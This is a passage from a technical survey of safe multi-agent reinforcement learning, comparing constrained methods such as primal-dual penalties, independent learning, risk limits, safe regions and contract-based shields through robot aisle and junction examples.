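Many algorithms, known as primal-dual methods, adjust the penalty during training. They raise λ, a Lagrange multiplier, while the agents exceed the limit and lower it while the agents are below the limit. Between adjustments, the agents maximise the penalised reward. For a single agent that sees the full state, the highest penalised reward at the right λ equals the highest reward achievable within the limit.

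Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two values can differ for a team. This difference is called the duality gap. We can picture their example as two robots that each choose one of two aisles to inspect. An inspection counts, and earns 1, only if both robots choose the same aisle. The safety rule requires an inspection of each aisle in at least one round out of sixteen.

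If the robots could toss a shared coin before each round, they could always go to the same aisle and cover both often enough, earning 1 per round. But they choose independently. If each goes to the first aisle with probability 1/4, they inspect it together in 1/16 of rounds and the second aisle together in 9/16, so they earn 10/16 = 0.625 per round. No pair of independent policies does better within the limits. This is 0.375 less per round than with the shared coin, or 0.75 less in the discounted total that Chen and colleagues use, where γ is 0.5.

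For any penalties, some best response sends both robots to the same aisle every time. When Chen and colleagues simulated the primal-dual method, it alternated between "always the first aisle" and "always the second", so each policy neglected one aisle. If the robots kept alternating in step, both aisles would get enough inspections over time. But if an operator stopped training and installed the latest policies, nobody would inspect one of the aisles. In general, Chen and colleagues' bound on how far the method breaks the limits shrinks with training to twice the duality gap rather than to zero.

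They also propose a method without penalties. When the agents are breaking a limit, they update their policies to fix it, and otherwise they update to increase the reward. In the aisle example, this method comes close to the best independent policies from suitable starting points, and in simulation it met both limits after about 2,500 updates.

The method without penalties can fail where penalties succeed, though. In another example, the robots must choose the same aisle 90% of the time, but only the first aisle earns a reward. The primal-dual method finds the best policy in one round. The method without penalties never meets the requirement if the robots' probabilities of choosing the first aisle initially add up to exactly 1. If A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.8, each moves towards the other's probability, and both approach 0.5, where they match only half the time. A slight imbalance at the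 start should be enough to prevent this, but neither method is reliably better than the other.

### Learning independently under a limit

Both of these methods let agents communicate over a network. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, ask whether agents can learn without communicating. A constrained Markov potential game is a Markov potential game with a limit on an expected total cost. In their version, every agent incurs the same cost, and each agent sees the state, its own actions and rewards, and the cost, but not the other agents' actions.

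Each agent estimates the cost from what it observes. If the estimate is within the limit with a margin to spare, the agent adjusts its policy to earn more. Otherwise, it adjusts its policy to lower the cost. An extra term keeps every agent close to its policy from the start of the round, which makes each round's problem much easier to solve. Jordan and colleagues prove that at least one round produces an approximate generalised Nash equilibrium, or does so on average when agents must estimate costs and gradients from experience.

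The limit makes learning slower. The number of samples in the theorem grows as 1/ε⁷, compared with 1/ε⁵ in the benchmark result without a limit. Halving ε therefore takes about 128 times as many samples instead of 32. In a simulated market where small producers sell electricity, the agents kept total energy within the limit on average.

The agents must also start from a joint policy that is strictly within the limit. Robots that start by always waiting at the junction meet this condition, but in a more complicated task, finding a safe starting policy may be intractable. The theorem also does not rule out poor equilibria. With a 1% limit on collisions, the joint policy in which B always crosses and A crosses 1% of the time meets the definition of an equilibrium, although it earns 1.03 instead of 3.01.

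### Averages, bad days and every moment

If a warehouse has 99 shifts without an accident and one shift with accidents costing 100, the average cost per shift is 1, which satisfies a limit of 5. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues) instead limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The worst 5% of these shifts have an average cost of 20, which would break the limit.

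Their theory splits the team's cost into a weighted sum of separate costs, one for each agent. The cost of a collision at the junction can't be split this way. Either robot can cross at no cost if the other waits, so each robot's separate cost would have to be the same whether it crosses or waits. The sum would then be zero even when both cross, which is the only case that causes a collision.

Li and Azizan require the agents to meet the safety rule at every time step. Checking whether something has already gone wrong isn't enough to ensure this. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs half a metre to stop. If it is 0.3 metres from a junction where its partner has broken down, it hasn't collided yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

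Each agent therefore learns a safety policy and a task policy. Together, the safety policies are meant to keep the team out of danger for as long as possible, regardless of reward. The safe region is the set of states from which they can do this forever. Inside it, the agents follow their task policies to increase the reward, but each may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep everyone safe. Outside it, they follow their safety policies. The agents update one at a time, in random order, and Li and Azizan prove that they converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium and that the known safe region never shrinks during learning.

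Agents that start in the final safe region stay safe forever under the final policies. However, the region may be smaller than it could be, because the safety policies reach only a Nash equilibrium, so the agents could miss a way of staying safe that requires two of them to change at once. The proof also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that each joint action has a predictable result. At the junction, a team that starts with B crossing would stay there and safely earn 1.

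The practical version of the method uses neural networks and Lagrange multipliers, so the proof no longer applies directly. In simulated robot tests, it got more reward than two earlier constrained methods and generally broke the rules less often. On one robot, it broke the speed limit heavily early in training because it learned to move fast before it learned to slow down.

Multipliers cause particular trouble when the limit is zero. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain that the total violation can't be negative, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. Learning steps grow with λ, and training becomes unstable. They instead set a cap z on the task's cost. For a given z, the agents minimise the larger of the worst violation and the amount by which the task's cost exceeds z. During operation, each robot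 looks for the smallest z that still allows everyone to stay safe.

In tests with small drones, this method completed two cooperative tasks with no safety violations, while methods that plan ahead with a model either got stuck or behaved unsafely. In one task, two drones took turns to keep a moving target in view. The theory covers identical agents that train together.

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) addresses the coordination failures behind many violations. Each agent predicts from its own observations whether a violation is likely soon. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent uses a shared board to tell its partners its position, its intention and whether it will yield. The table gives averages over simulated tasks in which the agents must control their speed.

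| Method | Uses the limit in training | Best return within the limit | Cost at the end | Highest cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | No | 866 | 525 | 855 |
| HAPPO | No | 1,023 | 536 | 792 |
| MACPO | Yes | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Co2PO | Yes | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |

Kuba and colleagues developed HAPPO, and their theory guarantees that the shared reward never falls between rounds. The guarantee does not limit costs outside the reward, and HAPPO's final cost was 536. Co2PO's best return within the limit was 7% higher than that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty, but its final cost was eight times as high and its highest cost during training was over a hundred times as high. Patel and Truong accept early violations in exchange for faster learning, which would be reasonable in a simulator but not on a warehouse floor. In a second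 group of tasks, where agents move through a shared space with hazards, no method got within the limit in the training time allowed.

### Shields and promises

A shield blocks unsafe actions before an agent can take them, so it works during training as well as afterwards. At the junction, a central shield with access to both robots' intended actions can block only the collision and allow every safe joint action. If each robot has its own shield, without access to the other robot's intended action, each shield must block its robot from crossing because the other might cross. Both robots then wait forever and earn 0.

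Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from an example of the same form and solve it with promises. If B promises always to wait, A's shield can let A cross. A contract is a set of such promises, one for each agent, that together guarantee the whole team's safety. The method checks the whole contract against a model of the environment before the agents rely on it, then gives each agent a list of the actions it may take in each situation.

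*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) already used promises of this kind, but its designers wrote them by hand. The approach of Adalat and colleagues searches for promises and checks them all together, so agents can rely on one another's promises in a circle. A learning algorithm then tries the approved contracts and favours those that earn the team the most. At the junction it would compare "B always waits", which earns 3, with "A always waits", which earns 1. The team can escape the poor equilibrium because changing the contract changes both robots' permitted actions at the same time.

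Adalat and colleagues prove that their shields prevent every violation of the stated rule, and that the team can still reach its best safe policy if the available contracts can express it. They tested the method in six environments. The guarantee depends on an accurate finite model of the environment and on a rule that covers the harm in question. For example, a contract for the junction would not prevent near-misses in the walkway. Zhang and colleagues add that shields are hard to build for many agents and can leave them in deadlock, like the two robots that both wait.

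### After one robot changes

The limits work differently when an operator upgrades only A. The last column of the table follows from each method's assumptions, not from experiments with upgrades.

| Method | Who must know about the limit | What an upgrade to A could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | Every agent observes the common cost | All agents must run the same algorithm |
| Li and Azizan | Every agent sees the full state and uses a common estimate of safety | New abilities change which states are safe |
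| Liu and colleagues | A central component estimates the cost in training | The estimate of rare, costly outcomes reflects A's old behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every agent trains under the limit, then checks its own part of it | The agents must be identical |
| Patel and Truong | A central component sees the cost in training, and agents share warnings later | B learned to predict danger from the old A |
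| Adalat and colleagues | The designer knows the full rule, and each agent needs only its permitted actions | New actions or effects make the checked model wrong |

If the upgrade doubles A's top speed to 2 metres per second without improving its brakes, its stopping distance grows from half a metre to 2 metres. A robot moving at top speed towards a blocked junction 1 metre away could stop in time before the upgrade but not after it. The old safe region would still include that position, so the operator has to recompute the region even though the reward and the safety rule haven't changed.

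A shield works better against an upgrade that changes only how A learns. It restricts A's actions whatever policy A has, so a higher learning rate can't lead to a forbidden action. But if the new software removes A's shield, safety depends on which robot was supposed to wait. If B always waits, A can do anything at the junction without hitting B. If A is supposed to wait, B crosses on the assumption that it will, and an upgraded A that no longer waits can collide with B.
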